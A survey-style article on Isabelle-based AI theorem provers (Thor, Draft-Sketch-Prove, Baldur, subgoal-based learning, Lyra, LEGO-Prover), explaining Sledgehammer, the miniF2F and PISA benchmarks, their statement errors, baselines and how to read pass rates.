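# Isabelle-based provers on the miniF2F benchmark: Thor, Draft-Sketch-Prove, LEGO-Prover and Lyra

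## Isabelle, Sledgehammer and the miniF2F benchmark

MiniF2F is a benchmark of 488 formally stated high-school competition problems for testing theorem-proving programs. Between 2022 and 2024, AI systems including Thor, Draft-Sketch-Prove, LEGO-Prover and Lyra proved a growing share of these problems in the proof assistant Isabelle. Most paired a language model with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that proves small steps automatically. To judge how much the language models contributed, readers need to know what Isabelle checks, what Sledgehammer can prove on its own, and what a miniF2F percentage measures.

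### Proof assistants and declarative proofs

A proof assistant is software in which a person or a program writes a proof in a formal language and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step. Isabelle inherits its kernel design from Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) describes this design, in which the kernel defines a data type of theorems and only the logic's inference rules can create values of that type. Tactics, the commands that simplify a goal or split it into smaller ones, lie outside the kernel, so a badly written tactic can fail or run forever but cannot produce a false theorem.

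Isabelle is convenient for testing a language model because it checks proofs automatically, so the model can generate any text and no human referee has to read the result. One loophole is that the commands `sorry` and `oops` leave a proof without completing it, so evaluators have to reject any output that contains them. A loophole that is harder to close is that no system can check whether a definition matches what its user meant, as Paulson and colleagues point out, and the same holds for the statement of a theorem. If somebody mistypes a competition problem, Isabelle will check a proof of the wrong problem.

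In many proof assistants, a proof is a list of tactics, so a reader of the file sees the commands but not the goals they act on. Paulson and colleagues compare this to blindfold chess. Isabelle's proof language, Isar, favours a declarative style in which the author states each intermediate claim and its justification. The keyword `assume` introduces a hypothesis, `have` states an intermediate claim, `obtain` names an object that must exist, and `show` states the goal. After each claim, the author writes `by` and the name of the proof method Isabelle should use to justify it.

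*Thor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. The proof assumes that √2 is rational and obtains coprime integers a and b, with b not zero, such that √2 = a/b. It then claims in turn that 2 = a²/b², that b² ≠ 0, that 2b² = a², that a is even, that a = 2c for some integer c, that b² = 2c², and that b is even. This contradicts a and b being coprime. A lecturer would write much the same steps on a blackboard, but Isabelle also needs a justification for each of the nine. Writing those by hand requires knowing the names of the right facts in a very large library.

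### How Sledgehammer fills in a step

Sledgehammer automates that search. It was the first of the hammers, tools that send a goal and some likely useful facts to external automated provers, then rebuild the proof inside the proof assistant. The survey *Hammering towards QED* (2016), by Blanchette, Kaliszyk and colleagues, lists four things a hammer needs: a way to select facts, a translation, strong automatic provers, and a method of reconstruction. Proving the claim "a is even" uses all four. At that point in the proof, 2b² = a² is already available as a fact, and the user invokes Sledgehammer on the claim.

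Sledgehammer begins with premise selection. An Isabelle session contains thousands of facts, far too many for an external prover to handle, so a relevance filter picks a few hundred that look related to the goal. Sledgehammer then translates the goal and these facts into a language the external provers accept. This is awkward because Isabelle/HOL uses higher-order logic, in which every term has a type and one can quantify over functions and predicates. Provers such as E, SPASS and Vampire traditionally use first-order logic, which has variables for individual objects only. Z3 and CVC4 are SMT solvers, which add built-in procedures for arithmetic.

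The provers now run under a time limit. If one of them finds a proof, Sledgehammer throws nearly all of it away. The printed proofs are hard to interpret and often ambiguous, so the designers chose to extract only the list of facts that the prover used, typically no more than eight according to Paulson and colleagues. With hundreds of candidate facts cut down to a handful, the problem is usually easy enough for a proof method that works through Isabelle's own kernel, such as `metis` or `smt`. Sledgehammer returns a single line for the user to paste into the proof. For this step it is:

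`by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)`

The line cites two library facts. `even_power` states that a power is even exactly when its base is even and its exponent is positive, and `oddE` lets one write any odd number as 2k + 1. One way to combine them is to suppose that a is odd. Then a² is odd, so a² = 2k + 1 for some k, which cannot equal 2b². General-purpose methods prove four of the nine steps without any named facts, while the line for 2b² = a² cites around ten, with names that few people would remember.

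This procedure does not require the external provers to be right. *Sledgehammer* (Paulson, 2022), a short history of the tool, describes the first version's greatest flaw as its unsound translation, which regularly led to "proofs" that Isabelle could not run. These wasted users' time but put no false theorem into the library. Paulson had already made the point in *Three Years of Experience with Sledgehammer* that users cannot trust the output and do not need to.

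Hammers still fail on many goals that look trivial to a person. Blanchette, Fontaine and colleagues give several reasons in *Towards Strong Higher-Order Automation*. The clumsy encoding into first-order logic can make a provable goal impossible to prove, at least in a reasonable time. The provers search breadth-first, so they cannot find long proofs even when each step is obvious. First-order provers also generally cannot do induction, which proves a claim for a base case and then shows that each case implies the next. Among the main provers at the time, only CVC4 supported any form of induction.

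An appendix to *Thor* illustrates the last problem with a lemma that deleting the largest element of a certain kind of search tree reduces its size by exactly one. The proof needs induction on the tree, with the right induction rule. The language model chose both and simplified the resulting cases, after which Sledgehammer finished a remaining goal by citing two facts about tree sizes.

Sledgehammer can also fail on simple steps in competition problems. *ProofAug* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the goal is to prove that the square of an integer leaves remainder 0 or 1 on division by 3. Sledgehammer could not finish the proof, even though earlier steps had established that the integer itself leaves remainder 0, 1 or 2 and that one may square the remainder instead of the number, which left only three cases to check.

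### The problems in miniF2F

Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) introduced the benchmark in *MiniF2F* to give different proof assistants a common test, which the field had lacked because each system had its own libraries and benchmarks. It consists of statements for the prover to prove. According to *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (Jiang, Welleck and colleagues, 2022), 260 of the 488 problems come from MATH, a dataset of school competition exercises. Another 160 come from the American contests AMC and AIME and from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and the remaining 68 were written specially for the benchmark at a similar level.

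The "Olympiad-level" in miniF2F's subtitle describes only some of its problems. One problem asks for a proof that the greatest common divisor of 180 and 168 is 12, which Isabelle can prove by computing it.

The problems are split into a validation set and a test set of 244 each. Developers may use the validation set to choose between models or to find examples for a prompt, and papers compare results on the test set. Versions exist for Lean, Metamath, HOL Light and Isabelle, though not all were available from the start. Wu, Jiang and colleagues note in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022) that the Isabelle statements were added to the public repository only in March 2022, so they considered it highly unlikely that the language models of the day had seen them in training.

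Turning a competition question into a theorem often makes it easier, because the theorem states the answer. In one miniF2F problem, Rachel's favourite number leaves remainder 5 when divided by 7, and a contestant has to find the remainder when five times that number is divided by 7. In the formal version, the prover is given the answer and only has to show that if n mod 7 = 5, then 5n mod 7 = 4. Verifying an answer is a different skill from finding one, so pass rates on miniF2F are not equivalent to competition scores.

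Some statements are also wrong. Liu and colleagues found typos in variable names and numbers, most of which made the theorem unprovable. They also found statements that use the wrong number type, an error that is harder to notice. Isabelle's natural numbers have no negatives, so 2 − 3 evaluates to 0. A problem that involves subtraction can therefore change its meaning, and may remain provable for reasons unrelated to the original question.

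Different groups repaired different copies, so several versions are in circulation:

- The original is OpenAI's repository.
- A repository at Meta, which its maintainers have gone on correcting, contains many fixes. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues announced these repairs but ran their own experiments on the original statements, to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.
- The file in the code release for *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* adds a statement and a proof in ordinary prose to each problem. Most later Isabelle papers use this one, mistakes included.
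- Liu and colleagues made a further corrected copy of the test set, on which their system's total came out 4.1 points higher, partly thanks to extra queries to the model.

No comparable count of errors exists for the original Isabelle statements as a whole, but there is one for Lean. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) checked both splits by hand, found 16 problems that were unprovable as stated, and corrected more than 300 statements for errors or oversimplification. These figures do not carry over to Isabelle, since each proof assistant has its own translation with its own mistakes, but they suggest how many errors can go unnoticed in a widely used benchmark. A few impossible problems hardly mattered when systems proved a third of the test set, but at 60% they make up a noticeable share of the problems still unproved.

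Many of the papers that report results on miniF2F also report results on PISA, another Isabelle benchmark. PISA takes its theorems from Isabelle's standard library and from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a large public collection of user contributions in mathematics and in software and hardware verification. It holds about 183,000 theorems, according to *Baldur* (First, Rabe and colleagues, 2023). All the standard library theorems go into the training set, and the Archive theorems are split 95/1/4 into training, validation and test sets. For *Thor*, Jiang and colleagues drew 3,000 test theorems at random. PISA is also the name of the software that came with the dataset, *PISA (Portal to ISAbelle)* (2021), which lets a Python program send proof steps to Isabelle and read the replies. A paper may therefore "use PISA" without reporting any results on the PISA theorems.

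PISA and miniF2F test different abilities. PISA theorems come from existing Isabelle libraries, and the test theorems resemble the training theorems in style and subject. MiniF2F has no training set of its own, and most of its problems require calculation or a trick. In the experiments for *Thor*, Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7% of the PISA sample but only 10.4% of the miniF2F test set, probably because library lemmas often follow from a few nearby facts, which Sledgehammer is good at finding.

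### Baselines and pass rates

The 10.4% is too low a baseline for measuring what a language model adds. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues noticed that Sledgehammer sometimes fails on goals that a simple tactic would close, so they built a second baseline that first tries 11 standard tactics, with ten seconds for each, and calls Sledgehammer only if they all fail. The tactics include `simp`, which rewrites with known equations; `eval`, which computes; `linarith` and `presburger`, which handle linear arithmetic; and `sos`, which proves polynomial inequalities using sums of squares. This baseline proved 20.9% of the test set (51 problems) and 18.0% of the validation set.

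The list of tactics, which any Isabelle user could write down in a minute, doubled the result without a language model. Any system that fills its gaps with this stronger prover should therefore be compared with the 20.9%. That figure depends on the setup, though. Liu and colleagues found that the code behind *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* appeared to stop Sledgehammer after about 35 seconds instead of the intended 120. They also warn that results vary with the processor, because a faster one gets further within the time limit.

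A pass rate is the share of problems for which at least one attempt gives a proof that the proof assistant accepts. The test set has 244 problems, so each counts for 0.41 percentage points, and a one-point lead means two or three problems. If the 244 were a random sample from a larger population of similar problems, the standard error of a pass rate p would be √(p(1 − p)/244). This is about 3.2 points at 50%, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 44% to 56%, and 2.6 points at 20.9%. People chose the problems by hand, so they are not a random sample, but the standard error still gives a sensible idea of how far a result might shift on another set of the same kind.

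Comparing two systems on the same problems requires knowing how many each one solves that the other misses, because the totals alone don't show how uncertain the difference is. For example, system A might lead system B by 8 problems, or 3.3 points. If A solves 12 that B misses and B solves 4 that A misses, the standard error of the difference is about 1.6 points and the lead looks real. If the numbers are 40 and 32, the lead is the same but the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the lead could easily be luck.

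A pass rate also means little without the number of attempts. Since Isabelle rejects every faulty proof, a failed attempt only uses computing time, and a problem counts as proved if one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a given problem in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Liu and colleagues measured the effect when they ran Draft-Sketch-Prove with a newer model. It proved 28.7% of the test set with one attempt per problem, 40.6% with ten and 49.2% with a hundred, a gain of 20.5 points from extra attempts alone.

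The amount of work in a proof attempt varies between systems. In Draft-Sketch-Prove, an attempt is usually one proof sketch from the language model, with the automated prover filling the gaps. In Thor, an attempt is a search that may query a much smaller language model up to 300 times.

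## Thor, Draft-Sketch-Prove and Baldur, 2022 to early 2023

Between May 2022 and March 2023, researchers tried three approaches that gave a language model different shares of the proof. Thor's model writes the proof one step at a time and calls Sledgehammer for the steps that suit it. In Draft-Sketch-Prove (DSP), a much larger model outlines the whole proof and leaves every justification to an automated prover. Baldur's model writes the complete proof, including the justifications, without calling Sledgehammer.

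### Thor

Thor deals with a weakness of earlier language-model provers, which had to name the facts that each step used. The Archive of Formal Proofs has more than 200,000 theorems, too many for a model to memorise, and a list of 300 candidate facts with their definitions was too long to fit in the input of the models of the time. Jiang and colleagues found that their model moved the proof forward in only 1.9% of the steps where it had to select facts, compared with 28.2% of the steps that needed none.

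Thor's developers solved this by changing the training data. PISA contains 2.49 million proof steps, and each training example pairs the current goal and the previous step with the step the human author wrote next. Wherever Sledgehammer can prove the goal, they replace the author's step with a special token that means "call Sledgehammer". In the proof that √2 is irrational, the line `by (smt (z3) even_power oddE)` becomes this token. Steps that Sledgehammer cannot replace, such as the start of an induction, stay as they are. The model therefore learns to recognise goals that Sledgehammer can prove, without having to predict which facts the proof will use.

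Running Sledgehammer on every step of a large library would take thousands of processor hours. The developers instead searched for the Isabelle methods `metis`, `meson` and `smt`, which are a sign that a proof's author pasted in a line from Sledgehammer.

Thor's language model has 700 million parameters, which was small even in 2022. To prove a theorem, the model proposes next steps and Isabelle runs them. Each step that works produces a new proof state, which is added to a queue. Thor continues from the state with the highest score (a best-first search). The score of a state reached by steps s₁, …, sₖ is log p(s₁) + … + log p(sₖ), where p(sᵢ) is the probability the model gave step sᵢ when proposing it. Each extra step lowers the score, so Thor finds a long proof only if the model gave most of its steps a high probability. The queue holds at most 32 states, and the search ends after 300 queries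 to the model, after 500 seconds, or when the queue is empty.

| Pass rate | PISA | miniF2F test |
|---|---|---|
| Sledgehammer alone | 25.7% | 10.4% |
| Language model alone | 39.0% | 24.2% |
| Either of the two, run separately | 48.8% | 27.5% |
| Thor | 57.0% | 29.9% |

On PISA, Thor proved 8.2 percentage points more of the theorems than the model and the hammer did between them when run separately, so many theorems probably needed both within the same proof. On miniF2F the margin is 2.4 points, or six problems, which could be luck. A smaller margin there makes sense because competition problems rely less on library facts. Thor did about as well as the plain model on proofs that cite at most one fact, but it found several times as many proofs that cite two or more.

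Jiang and colleagues also tested three variants of Thor on PISA:

- Without the previous proof step in its input, Thor proved 53.6%.
- With less random sampling from the model, it proved 55.7%.
- With the original training data, so that the model learned to write fact names as well, it proved 55.4%. In this variant, Sledgehammer ran whenever the model wrote `metis`, `meson` or `smt`.

With 3,000 theorems, each rate has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so only losing the previous step clearly made a difference. The result with the original data is 16.4 points above the model alone, so nearly all of Thor's gain came from running Sledgehammer at the right moments, and the special token added little.

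Improving the hammer helped even more. In *Magnushammer* (2023), Mikuła, Tworkowski and colleagues kept Thor's design but replaced Sledgehammer with a premise selector trained for the purpose. It turns the current goal and every available fact into vectors and picks the 1,024 facts whose vectors are most similar to the goal's. A slower model then reads each of these facts together with the goal and reranks them. Isabelle tries many tactics with the top fact, then the top two, the top four and so on. With this selector, Thor's pass rate rose from 57.0% to 71.0% on PISA and from 29.9% to 37.3% on the miniF2F test set, although the new system had about a quarter as many parameters.

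Magnushammer on its own, with no language model to write intermediate steps, proved 34.0% of the miniF2F test set, ten more problems than the original Thor. Its long list of tactics must explain part of this result, since a list of 11 had already doubled Sledgehammer's pass rate. The result also means that many miniF2F problems need only one well-chosen line, so a pass rate of around 30% is weak evidence that a model can plan a proof.

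### Thor with expert iteration

Thor's training proofs came from Isabelle's libraries and included no collection of competition problems. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu and colleagues tried to supply some. They had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, translate 3,908 problems from the training part of the MATH dataset into Isabelle statements, of which 3,363 were syntactically correct. They then used expert iteration, which repeatedly trains a model on correct proofs it has found itself.

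Thor proved 782 of the translated statements in the first round. Wu and colleagues added these proofs to the PISA data and retrained the model, which then proved 1,011. The pass rate on the miniF2F test set rose from 29.9% (73 problems) to 34.0% (83) after the first round of training and 35.2% (86) after the second.

Most of the translated statements were probably wrong, since Codex had translated only 38 perfectly in a sample of 150 that the researchers checked by hand. These errors do limited harm, because a proof of a mistranslated statement is still a correct proof that the model can learn from. False statements mostly drop out, since Thor cannot prove them unless their assumptions contradict each other.

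The gain required 3,920 hours on Google's TPU chips, including 3,200 spent searching for proofs of the translated statements. All the experiments in the original Thor paper took an estimated 1,160 hours. The gain may also partly come from training on similar questions, because more than half of miniF2F comes from other parts of MATH.

### Draft, Sketch, and Prove

DSP (October 2022) starts from a proof in ordinary prose. Jiang, Welleck and colleagues illustrate the method with the problem of showing that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1 for every real number a.

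The first stage is the draft, an informal proof written by a person or a language model. Here the draft reduces the problem to showing 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1, which follows by completing the square.

In the second stage, Codex turns the draft into a formal sketch, which is an Isabelle proof with a placeholder where each justification should be. Codex also copies sentences from the draft into the sketch as comments, next to the claims that formalise them. After stating 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 1 as its main claim, the sketch goes through five smaller ones:

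1. (a − 5/28)² = a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²
2. 0 ≤ a² − (10/28)a + (5/28)²
3. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28 · (5/28)²
4. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 28 · (5/28 · 5/28)
5. 0 ≤ 28a² − 10a + 25/28

Since 25/28 is less than 1, the main claim follows from the fifth, and the theorem follows from the main claim.

In the third stage, the automated prover behind the 20.9% baseline tries to fill each of the seven gaps separately. Most gaps are small. The second claim, for example, follows from just the first claim and the fact that a square is never negative. If the prover fails on any gap, the whole attempt fails.

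DSP uses existing models without further training. Codex receives a prompt containing three worked examples, picked at random from 20 that the researchers wrote by hand, followed by the new problem. Each problem gets 100 attempts, in which Codex writes either 100 sketches of one human informal proof or one sketch of each of 100 different model-written proofs.

DSP proved 39.3% of the test set (96 problems) from human informal proofs and 38.9% (95 problems) from drafts by the largest version of Minerva, a Google language model trained on mathematical text. It therefore hardly depended on people having solved the problems first. With 200 attempts per problem, DSP proved more problems across both splits from Minerva drafts (209) than from human proofs (203), probably because 100 different drafts offer more variety than one human proof.

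Better drafting models helped only up to a point. The success rate was 35.3% with either Codex or the smallest Minerva model (8 billion parameters) as the drafter, and 37.7% with the 62-billion version. The 540-billion version is better at mathematics than the 62-billion one, but each led to 199 proofs over the two splits. Jiang and colleagues suspect that sketching and proving had become the bottleneck.

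To find out what each part contributed, they removed the parts one at a time, using human informal proofs throughout:

| Version | Validation | Test | Problems proved (of 488) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DSP | 42.6% | 39.3% | 200 |
| Without comments in the sketch | 37.7% | 36.5% | 181 |
| Without informal proofs or comments | 38.9% | 34.0% | 178 |
| Without the automated prover | 32.8% | 30.3% | 154 |
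| Automated prover alone | 18.0% | 20.9% | 95 |

The automated prover made the largest difference. Without it, Codex had to write complete proofs, and 100 attempts per problem produced 154 proofs. Full DSP reached 154 proofs after seven attempts per problem.

Most of DSP's improvement came from Codex's ability to outline a formal proof and from having 100 attempts to do so, rather than from the informal proofs. DSP proved 105 more problems than the automated prover alone, and it still proved 83 more when Codex had no informal proof to follow. The effect of the informal proofs is also hard to separate from that of the comments, which copy their text. DSP proved 19 fewer problems without the comments, and only three fewer again when the informal proofs were also removed. On the validation set, removing both gave a slightly better result than removing only the comments.

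An incorrect draft can still lead to a formal proof. Jiang and colleagues checked 50 Minerva drafts that had led to successful formal proofs and found that 21 were flawed. Sixteen contained a clearly wrong step, and five were nonsense that only restated the conclusion.

In 13 of the 21 cases, the sketch used little of the draft and the automated prover found a proof by itself. One such draft only stated that 1529 leaves remainder 5 on division by 6, which Isabelle can confirm by calculation. In the other eight cases, Codex omitted or corrected the wrong steps. For example, one draft tried to prove by induction that 1 + nx ≤ (1 + x)ⁿ when x > −1. It started from n = 1, although Isabelle's natural numbers start from 0, and its algebra was wrong. Codex started the induction from 0, and the prover then finished the proof by citing `Bernoulli_inequality`, a library fact that is essentially the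 theorem itself. Jiang and colleagues present this as a correction by Codex, but the proof relied mainly on that library fact.

Correct drafts seem to matter more on harder problems. The automated prover could solve 23 of the 50 problems without a sketch, and only eight of their drafts were fully correct. For the remaining 27 problems, 21 drafts were correct and the other six had small errors.

A correct draft can also fail because of how it is written. The first problem of the 1959 IMO is to prove that the fraction (21n + 4)/(14n + 3) is always in lowest terms. The human solution used the common notation (a, b) for the greatest common divisor of a and b. In one of the resulting sketches, Codex copied this notation into Isabelle, where (a, b) is an ordered pair, and so claimed that two different pairs were equal, which no prover could prove. A Minerva draft instead gave the division steps,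 21n + 4 = 1 · (14n + 3) + 7n + 1 and 14n + 3 = 2 · (7n + 1) + 1, which Codex could state as equations and the prover could check. DSP proved the problem from this draft, but never from the human solution.

DSP's lead over Thor is smaller than it appears from the two methods' headline figures. With Codex as both drafter and sketcher, DSP scored 35.3%, practically the same as the 35.2% Thor reached after expert iteration. DSP needed no training run, but it relied on far larger models.

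### Baldur

Baldur, from March 2023, is a system for verifying software. Its developers tested it only on PISA and report no miniF2F result, so it cannot be compared directly with DSP.

First and colleagues trained two versions of Minerva, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, to write a whole proof from the statement of a theorem. Isabelle checks the proof, and if it fails, the model writes another. The method does not use search or call Sledgehammer, but the training proofs contain many lines that people generated with Sledgehammer, so the model can learn to write such lines itself.

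One example in the Baldur paper is a theorem about a function f with f(0) = 0 and f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), which states that applying f to a sum gives the same result as applying f to each term and then adding. The human proof treats finite and infinite sets separately and uses induction for the finite ones. Baldur's two-line proof applies an induction rule that covers both cases, then simplifies. Sledgehammer cannot prove the theorem by default because the proof needs induction.

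With 64 attempts per theorem, the smaller model proved 40.7% of the 6,336 test theorems, slightly more than the 39.0% that Thor's language model proved without the hammer. Adding the text that comes before the theorem in its source file raised this to 47.5%, and the larger model reached 47.9%. The researchers examined five theorems that the model could prove only with this extra text, and found that it had adapted a nearby proof in three of them. The extra text is useful when extending an existing project, but would help less at the start of a new one. First and colleagues warn that Minerva's original training data may have included some of the test proofs.

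Thor remained well ahead at 57.0%. Its lead was largest in mathematics, where it proved 50.5% of the theorems and Baldur proved 41.9%, a gap that First and colleagues attribute to Sledgehammer's premise selection. Baldur needed less TPU time, about 35 seconds per theorem compared with 216 for a search with Thor's kind of language model. These figures exclude the time Isabelle spends on checking.

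Baldur and Thor often proved different theorems. First and colleagues counted the theorems that either system had proved, which came to 65.7% of the test set. *A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (2025) describes this as Baldur's result when combined with Thor's approach, which could wrongly suggest a joint system. Extra attempts of any kind would have produced some of the increase, since ten differently trained versions of Baldur together proved 58.0%.

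Baldur's other contribution is proof repair. When Isabelle rejects a proof, it returns an error message, such as one saying that it could not determine which induction rule to use in line 1. Earlier systems discarded these messages. To use them, First and colleagues collected failed proofs of the training theorems and trained a second model to produce the original human proof from the theorem, the failed proof and the error message. The model therefore learns to use the failure to write a new proof, which may look nothing like the failed one.

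Repairing one failed proof per theorem added 4.2 points to the result of a single attempt, but a second ordinary attempt would also have added some. When the number of samples was held equal, sixteen ordinary attempts proved 34.8% of the theorems, while eight attempts followed by up to eight repairs proved 36.3%. First and colleagues also trained a repair model that saw the failed proof without the error message, and it did no better than ordinary attempts with the same number of samples. The error message therefore seems to account for the gain of 1.5 points, or about 95 theorems.

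That gain is modest, and the 47.9% result includes no repair. The gain may be small partly because Isabelle's message describes only the first error, usually in the opening lines, so the model gets little practice at fixing later ones. Repair was still difficult in January 2026, when *Vibe Coding an LLM-powered Theorem Prover* (2026) described an Isabelle prover whose component for filling gaps and repairing proofs was far less effective than intended.

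## Subgoal-based proofs, Lyra and LEGO-Prover, 2023

Three systems from 2023 kept the DSP pipeline, in which a language model turns an informal proof into a formal sketch and an automated prover fills the gaps. Subgoal-based learning (May) changed the worked examples in the prompt. Lyra (September) changed what happens when a proof fails, and LEGO-Prover (October) added a library of lemmas that the system proves as it goes. The best test pass rate rose from DSP's 39.3% to 51.2%. The developers also switched to newer language models, and Lyra's developers doubled the number of attempts, so these pass rates don't isolate the effect of each change.

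### Subgoal-based learning

In *Decomposing the Enigma*, Zhao, Li and Kong (2023) argued that proofs written for human readers are not the best input for a language model. They replaced the informal proofs in DSP's examples with short lists of subgoals that correspond to steps in Isabelle. One problem is to show that 2n + 1 is divisible by 7 if n leaves remainder 3 on division by 7. Its subgoals are to write n as 7k + 3, substitute this into 2n + 1 and simplify, and show that the result is divisible by 7.

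The researchers wrote the first subgoals for 61 examples by hand and refined them over 15 rounds with ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). In each round, ChatGPT proposes subgoals and then tries to prove each one formally. If Isabelle rejects a proof, ChatGPT splits that subgoal into smaller ones and tries again. In one case, it failed on a subgoal, split it into three, and then had to split one of those in two. Isabelle accepted the proofs of all four resulting subgoals.

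The other change was to how examples are chosen for the prompt. Fewer than five of the 61 fit on average, and both the selection and the order affect the result. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into useful data step by step. Their model generates a path through a graph of the 61 examples, which determines both the selection and the order. They built the training data from the miniF2F validation set by giving ChatGPT random arrangements of examples and keeping those that led to a proof. This gave 137 proofs of 116 different problems.

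| Version (100 attempts) | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 41.8% | 38.5% |
| Diffusion model only | 44.3% (cumulative) | 40.6% |
| Subgoals only | 47.5% | 44.3% |
| Both | 48.0% (cumulative) | 45.5% |

The subgoals account for most of the improvement. They led to 14 more test problems being solved, and the diffusion model added only three, which could be due to chance. The newer language model probably contributed little, since ChatGPT without either change did about as well as Codex had in DSP. *Subgoal-Based Demonstration Learning for Formal Theorem Proving* (2024), the version published a year later, still reports 45.5% on the test set.

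The 48.0% on validation counts every problem proved either with the diffusion model or earlier, while the researchers were collecting its training data, so it is not an ordinary pass rate. Since 48.0% is 117 problems and data collection had already produced proofs of 116, the diffusion model seems to have added only one. Its clearer benefit was speed, since the system with both changes proved 94 test problems with 20 attempts per problem, as many as the version with neither change proved with 100.

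### Lyra

*Lyra* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-4 and works on proofs that Isabelle has rejected. Zheng, Wang and colleagues observed that GPT-4 often states a true claim but justifies it with the wrong tactic. In one problem, x leaves remainder 4 when divided by 19, and GPT-4 correctly claimed that x = 19 · (x div 19) + 4, where div is integer division. It tried to prove this with `simp` and a library fact about division. That failed, but `arith` proves the claim immediately.

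When a tactic fails, Lyra's first mechanism, Tool Correction, tries Sledgehammer and 11 standard tactics in its place. The attempt fails only if none of them works. DSP uses the same tools to fill the gaps in a sketch. Tool Correction extends them to steps where the model has written its own justification, so any gain from it comes from Isabelle's automation rather than better reasoning by GPT-4.

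The second mechanism, Conjecture Correction, sends the failed proof and Isabelle's error messages back to GPT-4 with an instruction to redo the proof. This kind of repair only requires a longer prompt, not a specially trained model like the one Baldur needed. After four revisions, Lyra discards the proof and starts again, so 200 attempts consist of 40 new proofs and 160 revisions.

GPT-4 sometimes misidentifies the error it is correcting. One AIME problem involves the expression 9y + 4/y, where y = x sin x is positive. GPT-4's proof failed at the step that rewrites this as (9y² + 4)/y. GPT-4 incorrectly commented that the two expressions were not necessarily equal. They are equal for every nonzero y, so the step only needed a better justification. The revised proof still claimed an equality, but gave the simplifier an extra library fact about dividing a sum.

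Zheng and colleagues tested the two mechanisms separately and together, with 200 attempts per problem:

| Version | Validation, human proofs | Test, human proofs | Validation, GPT-4 drafts | Test, GPT-4 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (equivalent to DSP) | 50.4% | 42.6% | 49.5% | 40.9% |
| Tool Correction only | 52.8% | 45.9% | 55.3% | 45.0% |
| Conjecture Correction only | 46.7% | 43.0% | 48.3% | 40.9% |
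| Both | 55.3% | 51.2% | 54.9% | 47.9% |

Tool Correction helped in every comparison, but Conjecture Correction alone had mixed results. It gained one test problem with human proofs and lost nine on the validation set. Zheng and colleagues note that Lyra can in theory still prove anything DSP can, because every batch begins with an ordinary DSP attempt. With a fixed budget, however, Lyra makes only 40 fresh starts to DSP's 200, and revising a bad sketch four times may help less than generating four new ones.

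The two mechanisms worked better together. With human proofs, Tool Correction alone solved eight more test problems and Conjecture Correction alone solved one more, but together they solved 21 more. This is probably because Tool Correction removes errors caused by badly chosen tactics, so more of the error messages that reach GPT-4 concern claims that are false or too big a step. The evidence is uneven, though. Adding Conjecture Correction to Tool Correction solved 13 more test problems and six more validation problems with human proofs, but with GPT-4 drafts it solved seven more test problems and one fewer validation problem.

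Lyra's main result of 51.2% is 5.7 points above subgoal-based learning, but Lyra used twice as many attempts. At 100 attempts each, Lyra proved 47.1% with human proofs, only four problems more than subgoal-based learning, and 44.2% with GPT-4 drafts, slightly less than subgoal-based learning. The change from Codex to GPT-4 seems to have mattered little on the test set, where GPT-4 without either of Lyra's mechanisms proved one more problem than Codex had with the same human proofs and number of attempts. On the validation set, it proved 13 more.

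Zheng and colleagues also highlight a proof of problem 5 from the 1974 IMO. Place four positive numbers a, b, c and d in order around a circle, and divide each by the sum of itself and its two neighbours. This gives four fractions, starting with a/(a+b+d), and the problem asks for all possible values of their sum, S. The answer is every number strictly between 1 and 2. A full solution has to show that S always lies in this range and that it takes every value in it. The formal theorem states only the first part, 1 < S < 2.

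Lyra's short proof gets the lower bound by replacing every denominator with a+b+c+d, which makes each fraction smaller and gives a total of 1. It gets the upper bound by replacing the denominators with a+b in the first two fractions and c+d in the others, which makes each fraction larger and gives a total of 2. The human solution that Lyra received also uses a longer argument with limits to show that S can take every value in between. Lyra did not need to formalise that part, and without it the proof would not have been a complete answer at the IMO.

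### LEGO-Prover

DSP, subgoal-based learning and Lyra treat each problem separately, so a lemma proved for one problem is not available for the next. *LEGO-Prover* (Wang, Xin and colleagues, 2024) tried to change this with a shared library of lemmas. It uses ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and runs two groups of processes in parallel. The prover works on the benchmark problems, and the evolver adds to the library.

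The prover starts from an informal proof. In the first step, called the decomposer, ChatGPT rewrites the proof as steps closer to the structure of an Isabelle proof. It also writes requests, which are formal statements of lemmas that might help. LEGO-Prover then searches the library for lemmas similar to the requests and to the problem itself, and adds four to six of them to the prompt for the next step, the formalizer, in which ChatGPT writes a complete Isabelle file. This file can include new lemmas before the main theorem. If a tactic fails, LEGO-Prover tries Sledgehammer and 11 standard tactics, much as Lyra does. Lemmas that Isabelle accepts go into the library, and the statements of those that fail become requests.

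In one of the paper's examples, the goal is to prove that ln(a/b)/ln a + ln(b/a)/ln b ≤ 0 when a ≥ b > 1. With x = ln a and y = ln b, the left side equals 2 − (x/y + y/x), so it is enough to show that x/y + y/x ≥ 2. The library contains the lemma x² + y² ≥ 2xy. ChatGPT proves the inequality as a new lemma by applying the library lemma to √(x/y) and √(y/x), then uses the new lemma to prove the theorem.

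Wang and colleagues expected most lemmas from the prover to be too specific to use elsewhere, so they added the evolver. It tries to prove outstanding requests and prompts ChatGPT to vary existing lemmas, for example by replacing specific numbers with variables or by making the statement harder. A new lemma enters the library if Isabelle accepts it and its text is not too similar to an existing lemma's.

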